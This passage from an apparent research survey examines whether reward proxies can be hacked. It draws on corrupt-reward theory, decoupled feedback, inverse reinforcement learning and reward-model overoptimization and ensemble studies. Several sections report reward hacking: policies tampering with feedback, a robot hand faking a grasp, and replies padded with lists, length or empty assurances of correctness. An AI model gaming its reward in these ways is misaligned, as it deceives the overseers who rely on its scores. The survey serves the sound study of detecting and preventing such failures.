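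The inversion is exact because every policy collects a reward at each of the same t steps. It does not carry over directly to the cleaning robot because its plans include different numbers of rooms. Replacing each room's value in [1,1,1] with 1 minus that value gives [0,0,0], which describes an owner who doesn't care about cleaning. To describe an owner who wants the house dirty, the tester would have to subtract each plan's total from 3, so that cleaning nothing is worth 3 and cleaning everything is worth 0.

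Not all true rewards are equally plausible. A person who rewards a robot for each clean room almost certainly does not want a dirty house, so a true reward that is the opposite of the proxy is implausible. Everitt and colleagues themselves call their theorem unsurprising, because if every corruption function is allowed, the observed reward need not have any connection to the true reward. They take this as a reason to state precisely how the two are related.

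But a tester who dismisses the mirror world relies on something other than the proxy, such as knowledge of what people want from cleaning. This knowledge may also be too coarse to settle the question. [1,1.5,2] and [1,1.5,3] are both plausible ways to value three rooms, but the proxy [1,1,1] is unhackable under the first and hackable under the second. Assigning probabilities does not remove the problem. If a tester thinks that every kitchen value between 1.5 and 3.5 is equally likely, the proxy has a 50% chance of being unhackable on the eight plans. That figure comes entirely from the tester's beliefs about the kitchen, and watching the robot collect proxy reward will never change it, because the observations would be the same whatever the kitchen's value.

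### Trusted states and a limit on corruption

Everitt and colleagues then add assumptions that connect the observed reward to the true one. Some states may be *safe*, meaning that the designers have made sure the reward there is correct, for example when the agent is back in the laboratory. At most q of the remaining, *risky* states are assumed to be corrupt. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming instead that the observed reward is never off by more than a small amount, but rejected this because all their examples violate it. For example, the shower has the highest possible observed reward but may have a true reward of 0.

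These assumptions are not enough for two Bayesian agents, which assign a probability to each possible world and update those probabilities as they observe rewards. One maximizes expected observed reward. The other maximizes expected true reward and treats observed rewards only as evidence, so it has no incentive to seek a state it believes is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues also make the environment easy by letting the agents reach every state and stay there, and by giving many of the risky states high true rewards.

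Even so, for any limit q above 1 there is a class of worlds in which both agents' average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states this is 0.99, out of a maximum of 1. After exploring, each agent settles in the state that its beliefs favour. The class contains a world with the same observed rewards, and at most two corrupt states, in which that state has the lowest true reward and another has a true reward of 1. For the agent that seeks true reward, the result requires beliefs that single out one state as best, which almost all possible beliefs do.

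A tester who knows a limit on corruption therefore knows the maximum number of states with wrong rewards, but not which states they are. Optimization makes this worse because it takes the policy to states with high proxy reward, which may be the corrupt ones. An agent can still use the limit if it optimizes less hard. Everitt and colleagues analyse an agent that picks a state at random from those with observed reward above a threshold and then stays there. In the same easy environments, if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, its average regret is at most about 0.06. The agent never finds out which states are corrupt, so this bound limits the harm but doesn't establish whether the proxy is hackable.

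Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that corrupt rewards are "spiky", meaning that they stand out from the rewards around them. If so, their algorithm can detect the corrupt states, and in two simple grid worlds it found them and learned the best policy. It would miss a corruption that changes rewards smoothly over a large region.

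*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) proves a comparable result for rewards learned from human preferences. If few enough of the labels are corrupt, the learned reward can be as accurate as one learned from clean labels. The guarantee covers scattered errors, but a bias that all annotators share could corrupt far too many labels for it to apply.

### Decoupled feedback

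In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. If a robot's reward sensor fails in the shower, every measurement of the shower's reward comes from the failing sensor. Everitt and colleagues call the alternative *decoupled feedback*, where the agent can observe the reward of one state while in another. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower.

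Their smallest example has two states, possible rewards of 0 and 1, and at most one corrupt state. If an ordinary agent observes 0 in state A and 1 in state B, it can rule out only that A is truly worth 1 and B is truly worth 0, because then both observations would be wrong. Three possible pairs of true rewards remain. An agent with decoupled feedback can ask about both states while in either one. If it is told in both states that A is worth 0 and B is worth 1, those must be the true rewards, because otherwise both states would be corrupt.

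A hackability test does not always need to identify the true reward. In all three cases that the ordinary agent cannot rule out, the true reward either ranks B above A or values them equally. None of these reverses the proxy's order, so the proxy is unhackable in every case. This result depends on there being only two possible rewards. If a reward of 0.5 is also possible, and the agent observes 0.5 in A and 1 in B, then B alone could be corrupt and have a true reward of 0, which would reverse the order.

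The paper's general condition for learning the true reward assumes that at most q states are corrupt and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must be able to observe the reward of every state in at least one of two ways:

- from some safe state, where the observation is always correct; or
- from more than 2q states, so that a majority vote gives the right answer.

When q is 3, seven observations are enough, because at most three can be wrong and the correct ones all agree. An exploring agent then learns the whole true reward function in a finite expected number of steps, and the average regret of the Bayesian agent that seeks true reward falls to zero. The agent failed earlier because it lacked the right data.

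A finite number of steps can still be very large. For an agent that moves at random, the proof gives an upper bound of 4D·k^(2D)·N³ steps, where N is the number of states, k is the number of actions and D is the expected number of steps needed to get between the two states that are farthest apart. With 10 states, 2 actions and D equal to 5, the bound is about 20 million steps. An agent that explores better could be much faster.

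In ordinary reinforcement learning, each state's reward is observable only from that state, so the condition is met only if there is no corruption or every state is safe. Occasional careful evaluations in the laboratory can meet it, because a supervisor can judge any state from a safe one. According to Everitt and colleagues, stories about human life could also meet it, since people can tell them almost anywhere and about almost any situation.

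These conclusions hold for sensory corruption, where the error depends on where the agent is when it receives the feedback. A supervisor who misjudges showering will misjudge it from every room, so all the observations agree on the wrong answer and a vote among them cannot correct it. Everitt and colleagues say that correcting such mistakes probably requires other assumptions. Without any assumptions, decoupled feedback does not help the agent, because the agent cannot distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way.

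In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) instead assume that a supervisor scores possible actions and that corruption may add any amount to the score. The amount can depend on the state the agent has reached but not on which action the supervisor is scoring. For example, a button might add 10 points to every score. Their algorithm draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one and asks for a score on the other. Pressing the button then inflates the scores of all actions equally on average, so the agent gains nothing by learning to press it. In a simulated 3D environment, standard algorithms learned to tamper with the feedback, but the decoupled ones did not.

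The agent never learns how large the added amount is, but it can still compare actions, which a hackability test requires. The assumption excludes corruption that favours particular actions, as when a supervisor always overrates flattering replies.

### What behaviour reveals about the true reward

A developer might also try to infer the true reward by watching people, an approach called *inverse reinforcement learning*. If a homeowner always cleans the kitchen first, the kitchen probably matters most to them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this inference depends on assumptions about how rational the person is.

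Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. Even perfect knowledge of what a person would do in every situation therefore rules out no reward function. They note that this leaves an agent as ignorant as one that faces arbitrary corruption, so the regret bound of Everitt and colleagues applies here too.

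Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. They give three simple explanations that fit any policy at all:

- The person has no preferences and just follows the policy.
- The person gets a reward for each action that the policy prescribes, and greedily takes it.
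- The person gets a penalty for each of those actions, and perversely chooses the largest penalty.

Each of the three explanations takes only a few more lines of code than the policy itself, so a rule that favours short programs would rank all three near the top. If the correct explanation is that a person pursues R with planner p, the same behaviour also fits someone with the opposite reward, −R, whose planner reverses the sign of the reward before applying p. Adding the two minus signs barely lengthens the program, so we cannot use simplicity to tell whether the person wants R or −R.

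Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct explanation is much longer than the simplest ones, because it has to specify every human bias in detail. This is the weaker part of their case, since a long explanation could still be the shortest way to produce behaviour as complicated as a person's. Their argument about opposite rewards does not depend on this conjecture, and it is a more serious problem for a hackability test because −R reverses the order of every pair of policies that R distinguishes.

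An assumption about the planner can make the question answerable. A common one is that people choose better actions with higher probability, according to a fixed formula. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that, in this case, the person's behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping if the observer knows the discount factor and how the environment responds to actions. Shaping does not change the order of policies, so complete data on such a person would be enough to decide whether a proxy is hackable in that environment, although the observer would never learn the exact reward.

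*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows, by counting unknowns, that an observer needs still more assumptions to recover the exact reward. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards to find, but the person's policy supplies only 30 independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The observer has to fix the other 10, for instance by assuming the reward of one action in each state.

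However, the assumption about the planner has to be true, and for people it is doubtful. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. An observer who attributes this to an excessive weight on short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys late nights of writing, when in fact the student misjudged how long the paper would take. Even knowing the correct planner is not always enough. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study agents that discount the future hyperbolically, as people seem to do. They prove that the behaviour of these agents generally does not contain enough information to identify the best policy for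 their reward.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks. Without this second assumption, an optimal person with reward R would still look like someone minimizing −R. In experiments with simulated people who moved around a grid and had biases such as shortsightedness and overconfidence, learning the planner could recover rewards better than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network that represented the planner was inexact, which reduced accuracy more than learning the biases improved it.

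A few labelled examples might help. In *Learning human preferences*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) writes that the impossibility result is not a form of radical scepticism, and describes two possible outcomes of adding labels. In the optimistic case, a person labels a handful of behaviours as biases or preferences, and the algorithm can then learn the rest from psychology papers and novels. In the pessimistic case, biases and preferences are so entangled that the algorithm sorts the labelled examples correctly but makes large errors elsewhere. Armstrong argues that a more intelligent algorithm would still make these errors, because the labels do not determine the boundary between biases and preferences.

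## Experiments that simulate the true reward

An experimenter can choose a function that a computer can evaluate, treat it as the true reward, and optimize a proxy instead, measuring the return under both throughout. These experiments show how proxies of a certain kind fail, and they let researchers check whether a measurement made before optimization would have predicted the failure. They do not test the proxy that any particular developer plans to use.

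### A reward model in place of the labellers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the design that most later experiments on language models follow. They wanted to plot the quality of replies against optimization pressure. Human labels would have cost too much, because the differences in quality are small and fitting a curve takes many measurements. They therefore used a *gold reward model*, a network with 6 billion parameters that plays the part of the human labellers. The experiment has four steps:

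1. A policy writes two replies to each prompt, and the gold model scores both. The reply with the higher score counts as the preferred one. Gao and colleagues produced 100,000 such comparisons and set aside 10% of them for validation.
2. The researchers train proxy reward models on the comparisons. Their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimize a policy against one of the proxies, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning.
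4. The gold model scores the resulting replies.

Every proxy is smaller than the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which uses the same design to test groups of reward models, explains that this size difference imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.

Typically, the gold score rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues call this *overoptimization*.

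### The two curves

Gao and colleagues measure optimization pressure by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of the optimized policy from the initial one. For each reply, take the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the reply has become. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the replies of the optimized policy. It is 0 if the policy has not changed. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the initial policy's gold score set to 0, the curves that fit their data are

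best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d).

The values of α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α describes the early improvement and β describes how strongly overoptimization counteracts it. The curve peaks where its slope is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5 and returns to the initial policy's score at d = 5. The formula for the reinforcement learning curve probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

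The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000. They then tested it with n up to 60,000 and report that their formulas predict accurately. This is better evidence than a good fit to the original data, although it comes from one family of models and one set of prompts.

Gao and colleagues also conclude from the fall in the gold score that the proxies had errors other than independent noise. If a proxy equaled the gold score plus independent noise, and both were normally distributed with the same variance, selecting replies with a higher proxy score would raise the gold score by half as much on average. Optimization would then be inefficient, but it would not lower the gold score. They mainly blame replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it has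 stopped helping.

### What moved the peak

Proxy size had the clearest effect. As the proxy grew, β fell smoothly for both methods. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same, so the formula gives a later and higher peak for a larger proxy.

More training data also led to higher gold scores, but less smoothly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

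A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, since it started from a higher score, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Penalizing KL divergence during reinforcement learning worked like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

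### How later experiments changed the design

Developers often collect fresh labels during training and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula that covering the distance d in k equal stages raises the final gold score by βd log k, if α and β stay constant. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this process with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 410 million and proxies of 70 or 160 million. The reward models became more robust from round to round, which suggests that the coefficients do not stay constant. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth under every design they tried.

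The true reward does not rise and then fall for every proxy either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites an analysis of best-of-n in which the true reward may improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

Other researchers have replaced the gold model with an answer key, which can supply the true reward in mathematics, or with human votes on general conversation. These experiments also bear on the more practical question of whether an easily computed score for a reward model predicts how well a policy trained on that model will perform.

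### Accuracy as a predictor

Reward models are usually scored on *accuracy*, which is how often they give the higher score to the reply known to be better in a pair. Gao and colleagues guessed that proxy reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, but found only weak evidence for this.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested the link directly in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on the same data after randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served as the gold model for the other nine, giving 90 gold-proxy pairs. For each pair, they optimized one policy against the proxy and another against the gold model, then calculated the first policy's gain in gold score as a share of the second's. If optimizing against the gold model raises the gold score by 2 points and optimizing against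 the proxy raises it by 1.5, the share is 0.75.

More accurate proxies delivered a larger share, with a correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO (proximal policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm). Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, because policies trained on equally accurate reward models could perform very differently. Their setting may even overstate how well accuracy predicts the share, because random flips do not imitate a systematic bias that a policy could exploit on every prompt.

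The test pairs that best predicted the outcome of optimization paired a middling reply with a poor one for best-of-n, and one of the best available replies with a middling one for PPO. Wen and colleagues explain that PPO pushes the policy further, so the proxy's accuracy on very good replies matters more. Sampling the test replies from the policy to be optimized did not consistently improve prediction. The subject of the prompts also mattered. Accuracy on mathematics had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the outcome on mathematics under best-of-n, but only 0.15 under PPO.

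### A benchmark score and a training result

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models' scores on a harder accuracy test with the results of optimization. The test has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the reward model must pick the one correct reply out of four. The researchers also drew 16 replies per prompt from a language model on seven standard tasks, such as mathematics and coding, and kept the reply that each of 113 reward models scored highest. The average task score of the kept replies had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward model's score on the accuracy test.

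The results were different with PPO. The researchers trained the same starting policy with each of 17 reward models, then measured the average score on nine tasks. The starting policy had scored 54.1 before training.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Policy's task score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the policy | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Matched, but trained on flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
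| Mismatched | 5 | 65.6 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

The nine matched models' benchmark scores span 19 points, but their PPO results span little more than one. The model with the best PPO result had the second-lowest benchmark score. The benchmark did identify the reward models that the researchers had deliberately spoiled.

The five mismatched models had some of the highest benchmark scores but produced worse policies than the other nine. Three of them started from a different language model than the policy did, although both language models descend from the same base. The other two started from the policy's own model but were trained on different prompts from those in the PPO run. The model with the highest benchmark score also came first in the best-of-16 test, but using it in PPO raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern on four other benchmarks.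 They advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

These results are also limited as evidence about hackability because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each set of PPO runs. This is sensible if the aim is a good policy, but a later collapse would not appear in the table. PPO with a reward model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark reached 60.2, which shows that some amount of training on that reward model helps, but not what more training would do.

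### Measuring overoptimization itself

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for benchmarks that predict the shape of the curves. They worked on mathematics, where a correct answer serves as the true reward, and used 14 existing reward models instead of training proxies on a gold model's labels. For each model, they fitted one curve to the proxy score and another to the true score as best-of-n pressure grew. The *degree of overoptimization*, γ, is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true-score curve.

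γ measures the gap between the curves, so it is 0 when they coincide and can be large even if the true score never falls. Differences in γ still accounted for more than 70% of the variation in results after PPO.

Calculating γ with 500 problems and 1,024 answers to each requires a correct verdict on 512,000 answers. Kim and colleagues therefore compared how well 16 less demanding accuracy tests predict γ. One followed a common design, using human-written solutions as the correct answers and the output of an unaligned version of GPT-4 as the wrong ones. With one of the two policies, scores on this test accounted for 3% of the variation in γ. A test that compared three correct with three incorrect answers from a mixture of language models accounted for 94%.

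Part of the difference is length. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while the machine-written solutions averaged 407. A reward model could use such surface features to distinguish human from machine answers without evaluating the mathematics.

Kim and colleagues warn against choosing the test that predicts γ best. One test explained about 90% of the variation in γ but 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained 83% of the variation in PPO results. They recommend using γ as a tool for designing benchmarks, not as the goal.

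The same approach extends beyond mathematics if people judge the trained policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) calls full training runs "prohibitively expensive" and tries to predict their results from 12 cheaper measurements. To check such predictions, LMArena's *Preference Proxy Evaluations* trained one language model separately with each of nine reward models and collected 12,190 human votes in blind comparisons of the results. Each reward model picked the reply it scored highest from about 16 per prompt, so the optimization pressure was modest. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares its own ranking of reward models with a ranking based on their results under best-of-16 and PPO. An accurate ranking can help a developer choose between reward models, but even the top-ranked one may be hackable.

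### Trial optimization

A developer can also optimize lightly against the actual proxy and inspect the outputs. This takes less compute than a full training run, and it turns up outputs that the proxy scores highly, which a random sample may hardly contain. A reward model in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) had learned to give high scores to replies that contain apologies. Best-of-n selection with such a model should return a larger share of apologies as n increases, and a reader would soon notice.

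Experiments can also change the prompt instead of the model. Wahi reports that one automatic prompt revision raised a judge's approval of a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in finding defects did not change.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a small example that shows how much depends on the size of the trial. A language model gives one of three replies to a prompt:

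| Reply | Probability | True score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy looks sound on the model's ordinary behaviour, where its correlation with the true score is 0.88. But reply C has the highest proxy score and the lowest true score. The probabilities are enough to calculate what best-of-n would select:

| n | Share of reply C | Average proxy score | Average true score |
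|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 256 | 99% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Best-of-4 is clearly better than the unoptimized model, and best-of-16 is slightly better. A developer who also compares best-of-16 with best-of-4 sees that moving from 4 to 16 raises the proxy score but lowers the true score. If the true scores are right, this shows that the proxy is hackable in the strict sense.

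### What a small trial misses

Best-of-n can move a policy only so far. A reply has to appear among the n draws before the proxy can select it, so no reply can become more than n times as likely as before. The KL divergence, as an average of the logarithms of these increases, therefore cannot exceed log n. Wahi quotes a slightly tighter bound from earlier work:

KL divergence ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

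This gives a divergence of 1.8 for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Each further unit of divergence takes almost three times as many samples.

An exploit that the base policy produces once in a million replies would thus make up at most one in a thousand of the replies that best-of-1,000 selects. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy the previous update produced, so behaviour that was once very rare can become common in stages. Gao and colleagues mention optimized policies that wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better. A base policy might almost never write such an answer, but training could produce one by repeatedly rewarding slightly longer answers.

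A best-of-n result at a given KL divergence can't be assumed to hold for reinforcement learning at the same divergence. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of improvement, and also for the same amount of overoptimization. Proxy score was a better basis for comparing the two methods, because their gold scores were more similar at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores and reached a higher peak gold score. A cautious developer would therefore draw no conclusions from a best-of-n trial about proxy scores higher than the trial reached.

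A short run of reinforcement learning avoids the change of method, but it may end while the gold score is still rising and so not show where the score peaks. The results of Deng and colleagues and of Lyu and colleagues also suggest that a trial with a different learning rate or easier prompts may miss an exploit that would appear in the planned run.

The formula for best-of-n has only two unknowns, but fitting it to human scores is an unreliable way around this, because small errors in the scores make a large difference to the predicted peak even if the formula holds for the proxy in question. Suppose people score the selected replies and the average gain is 0.8 at d = 1, or about 6 samples, and 1.2 at d = 2, or about 150 samples. Then α is 1 and β is 0.2, and the peak lies at about 1,400 samples. If the second gain is 1.3, the predicted peak moves to about 62,000 samples.

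### Who judges the outputs

The outputs of a trial must still be judged, but this takes fewer judgments than a training set would. With 100 prompts and n = 64, the proxy scores 6,400 replies, but a person has to read only the 100 it selects and perhaps 100 unselected ones for comparison. This is enough to notice a large increase in apologies. A decline in quality of a few percent is harder to detect, and Gao and colleagues used a gold model because measuring such small effects requires so many labels.

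The judge must also be independent of the proxy. Wahi recommends that studies state what their independent evaluation measures and not treat it as an oracle, whether it is a second set of tests or an expert's review. The same concern applies when the judge is a gold model. Gao and colleagues note that their results might not transfer to real settings because reward models are substantially correlated with one another. If the gold model and the proxy share a blind spot, a policy can exploit it without lowering the gold score, which makes the proxy look safer than it is.

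They also expect that their GPT-3 series models were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy. More capable systems might do so, and the formulas could then no longer hold.

The main limitation that Gao and colleagues state is that their experiments measure the mismatch between a reward model and the labels it was trained on, but not the mismatch between those labels and what people actually want. They cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The people who watched it preferred this behaviour, so a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would have rewarded it too. No gold-model experiment can reveal this kind of failure, because the gold model's score is correct by definition.

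## Disagreement between reward models

Unlike a gold-model experiment, comparing several proxies with one another doesn't require a function to stand in for the true reward. A developer can train a group of reward models, called an *ensemble*, on the same human preferences, score each output with all of them, and distrust the proxy wherever the scores differ widely. The models should all learn which output is better where the training data makes this clear. Elsewhere they have to extrapolate, and they may do so differently.

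Reward models do behave this way to some extent. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models at each of three sizes to judge summaries of Reddit posts. On held-out comparisons, models of the same size were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. But when two models built on different pretrained networks each chose the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time, a disagreement that their accuracy scores did not reveal.

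### What the spread measures

For a given output, the score of model j can be written as

score of model j = true reward + c + u_j,

where c is an error that all the models share and u_j is the individual error of model j. Subtracting one model's score from another's cancels both the true reward and c. The spread of the scores therefore depends only on the individual errors.

Suppose five models score a reply whose true reward is 1. They share an error of 2, and their individual errors are −0.3, −0.3, 0, 0.3 and 0.3, which have a standard deviation of 0.3. Their scores are therefore 2.7, 2.7, 3.0, 3.3 and 3.3, with a mean of 3.0. A developer who assumed that the models err independently would estimate the standard error of this mean as 0.3/√5, or about 0.13. The mean is wrong by 2, about 15 times as much. A reply with a true reward of 3, the same individual errors and no shared error would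 get the same five scores.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove more generally that scores alone cannot identify the shared error, however many models there are. Adding any function of the output to the true reward and subtracting it from the shared error leaves every model's score unchanged. Everitt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a single proxy in their corrupt-reward argument. An ensemble can average away the individual errors, but this still leaves a single proxy, the true reward plus the shared error c.

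If the shared and individual errors vary independently from one output to the next, the error of the mean of J models has the variance

Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

If the models' shared and independent errors each have a variance of 1, the total error variance is 2 for a single model and 1.2 for the average of five, and it stays above 1 however many models are averaged. A shared error is dangerous only if it differs between replies to the same prompt. If all the models overrate every reply by the same amount, the error doesn't change which reply scores highest, but if they all overrate long replies, a long reply may score higher than a better short one.

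### Ensembles against a gold model

Coste, Anwar and colleagues obtained the most favourable results, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used the gold-model design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models with the same pretrained network, training data and settings. They differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. In one version of the experiment, the researchers also flipped 25% of the preference labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

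They compared three ways to turn five scores into one reward:

- The *mean* averages the scores.
- The *worst case* takes the lowest score.
- The *uncertainty-weighted* score is the mean minus a multiple of the variance of the scores. A multiple of 0.5 worked best for best-of-n.

The table applies these rules to three invented replies. The last is the reply from the example above.

| Reply | True reward | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
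|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2 | 1.7, 1.7, 2.0, 2.3, 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.96 |
| Overrated by one model | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 1.0 | −1.52 |
| Overrated by all models | 1 | 2.7, 2.7, 3.0, 3.3, 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.96 |

Ranking by mean score puts the reply that fools one model above the sound reply. The two conservative rules put the sound reply above it, but all three rules rank the reply that fools every model first.

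Coste and colleagues tested best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples per prompt. Selecting by the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted score produced no overoptimization, with or without flipped labels, but selecting by the mean did when labels were flipped. With 44-million-parameter proxies, the final gold score was about 30% higher than the average for single reward models on clean labels and about 75% higher on noisy ones.

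Overoptimization was harder to eliminate with PPO. The two conservative rules reduced it, but eliminated it only when the researchers added a small penalty on KL divergence, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a KL penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered the final gold score considerably. The overoptimization that remained without a KL penalty probably came from errors the models shared, since under the worst-case rule a policy gains only from replies that all five models rate highly.

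### Ensembles with different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues asked whether it matters how the reward models in an ensemble come to differ. Developers usually make a reward model by training a language model on a large body of text (*pretraining*) and then adjusting it on human preferences (*fine-tuning*). The researchers pretrained five networks from scratch at each size, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and the sample of text they saw. They then fine-tuned each network five times for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a dialogue, and summarizing news articles accurately.

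They built two kinds of five-member ensemble from these models. The members of a *pretrain ensemble* came from different pretrained networks, while those of a *finetune ensemble* all came from the same one.

On Reddit summarization with the largest reward models, the summary that a pretrain ensemble selected under best-of-n beat an unoptimized one 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a finetune ensemble and 85.3% for the average single model. In reinforcement learning, the evaluator's score sometimes fell while the training reward rose. This happened most with single models, in many cases with finetune ensembles, and with pretrain ensembles only at the smallest size.

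The evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it may have shared some of the errors it was meant to catch. A separate language model, not trained on the preference data, detected more reward hacking in the reinforcement learning runs.

The researchers also looked for specific ways in which trained policies had changed, and found five that ensembles did not prevent:

- *Lists.* In the dialogue task, about half of the ensemble-trained policy's replies contained a formatted list. In the human preference data, about 8% of preferred replies did, and about 8% of rejected ones.
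- *Length.* Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long.
- *Copying.* The longest passage that these summaries shared with the original post also doubled in length.
- *Brevity.* In the news task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became much shorter.
- *Missing numbers.* News summaries also left out numerical details, which would have given them more chances to be wrong.

The policies trained on individual members mostly changed in the same direction, so averaging the members could not remove the incentive. The list format is less clear, because it reached about 50% with only three of the five members. If a policy never produced lists, we can infer little from it about how its reward model would have scored them. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for outputs close to the boundary between good and bad in the training data, but underestimate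 it far from that data, because all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction there.

### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Coste and colleagues conclude that ensembles with conservative scoring can practically eliminate overoptimization under best-of-n sampling, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce but do not eliminate reward hacking. Ensemble diversity does not explain the disagreement, because Coste and colleagues used only finetune ensembles, whose members share the same pretraining, and Eisenstein and colleagues found this type to be weaker.

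The source of the labels is a better explanation. A gold model's score is correct by definition, so a bias that all five proxies learn from it does not count as an error. Human annotators may favour a feature that does not make a reply better, and every reward model trained on their choices can learn to favour it too. Random label flips, like those in the experiment of Wen and colleagues, do not imitate such a bias.

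The studies also differed in what they measured and how long they trained. A gold score shows only whether average quality, as measured by the gold model, has fallen. Eisenstein and colleagues examined the replies, so they could notice an excess of lists even where an automatic score was still rising. They also trained each policy roughly to convergence at several strengths of KL penalty, while the gold-model runs stopped after 3,000 steps of PPO. Longer training gives a policy more time to find errors that all the reward models share.

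On PPO the two studies are closer than their conclusions suggest. Both found that ensembles help and that some overoptimization can remain.

### Panels of language models as judges

More recent experiments often use language models as judges instead of trained reward models. A panel of models from different companies seems a more promising ensemble, because they differ in much more than a random seed.

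In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small language model on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Evaluators received each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", but not the correct answer. The reward was the logarithm of the probability they assigned to "Yes". When the model was its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed with longer training while the reward kept rising. Solutions filled up with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

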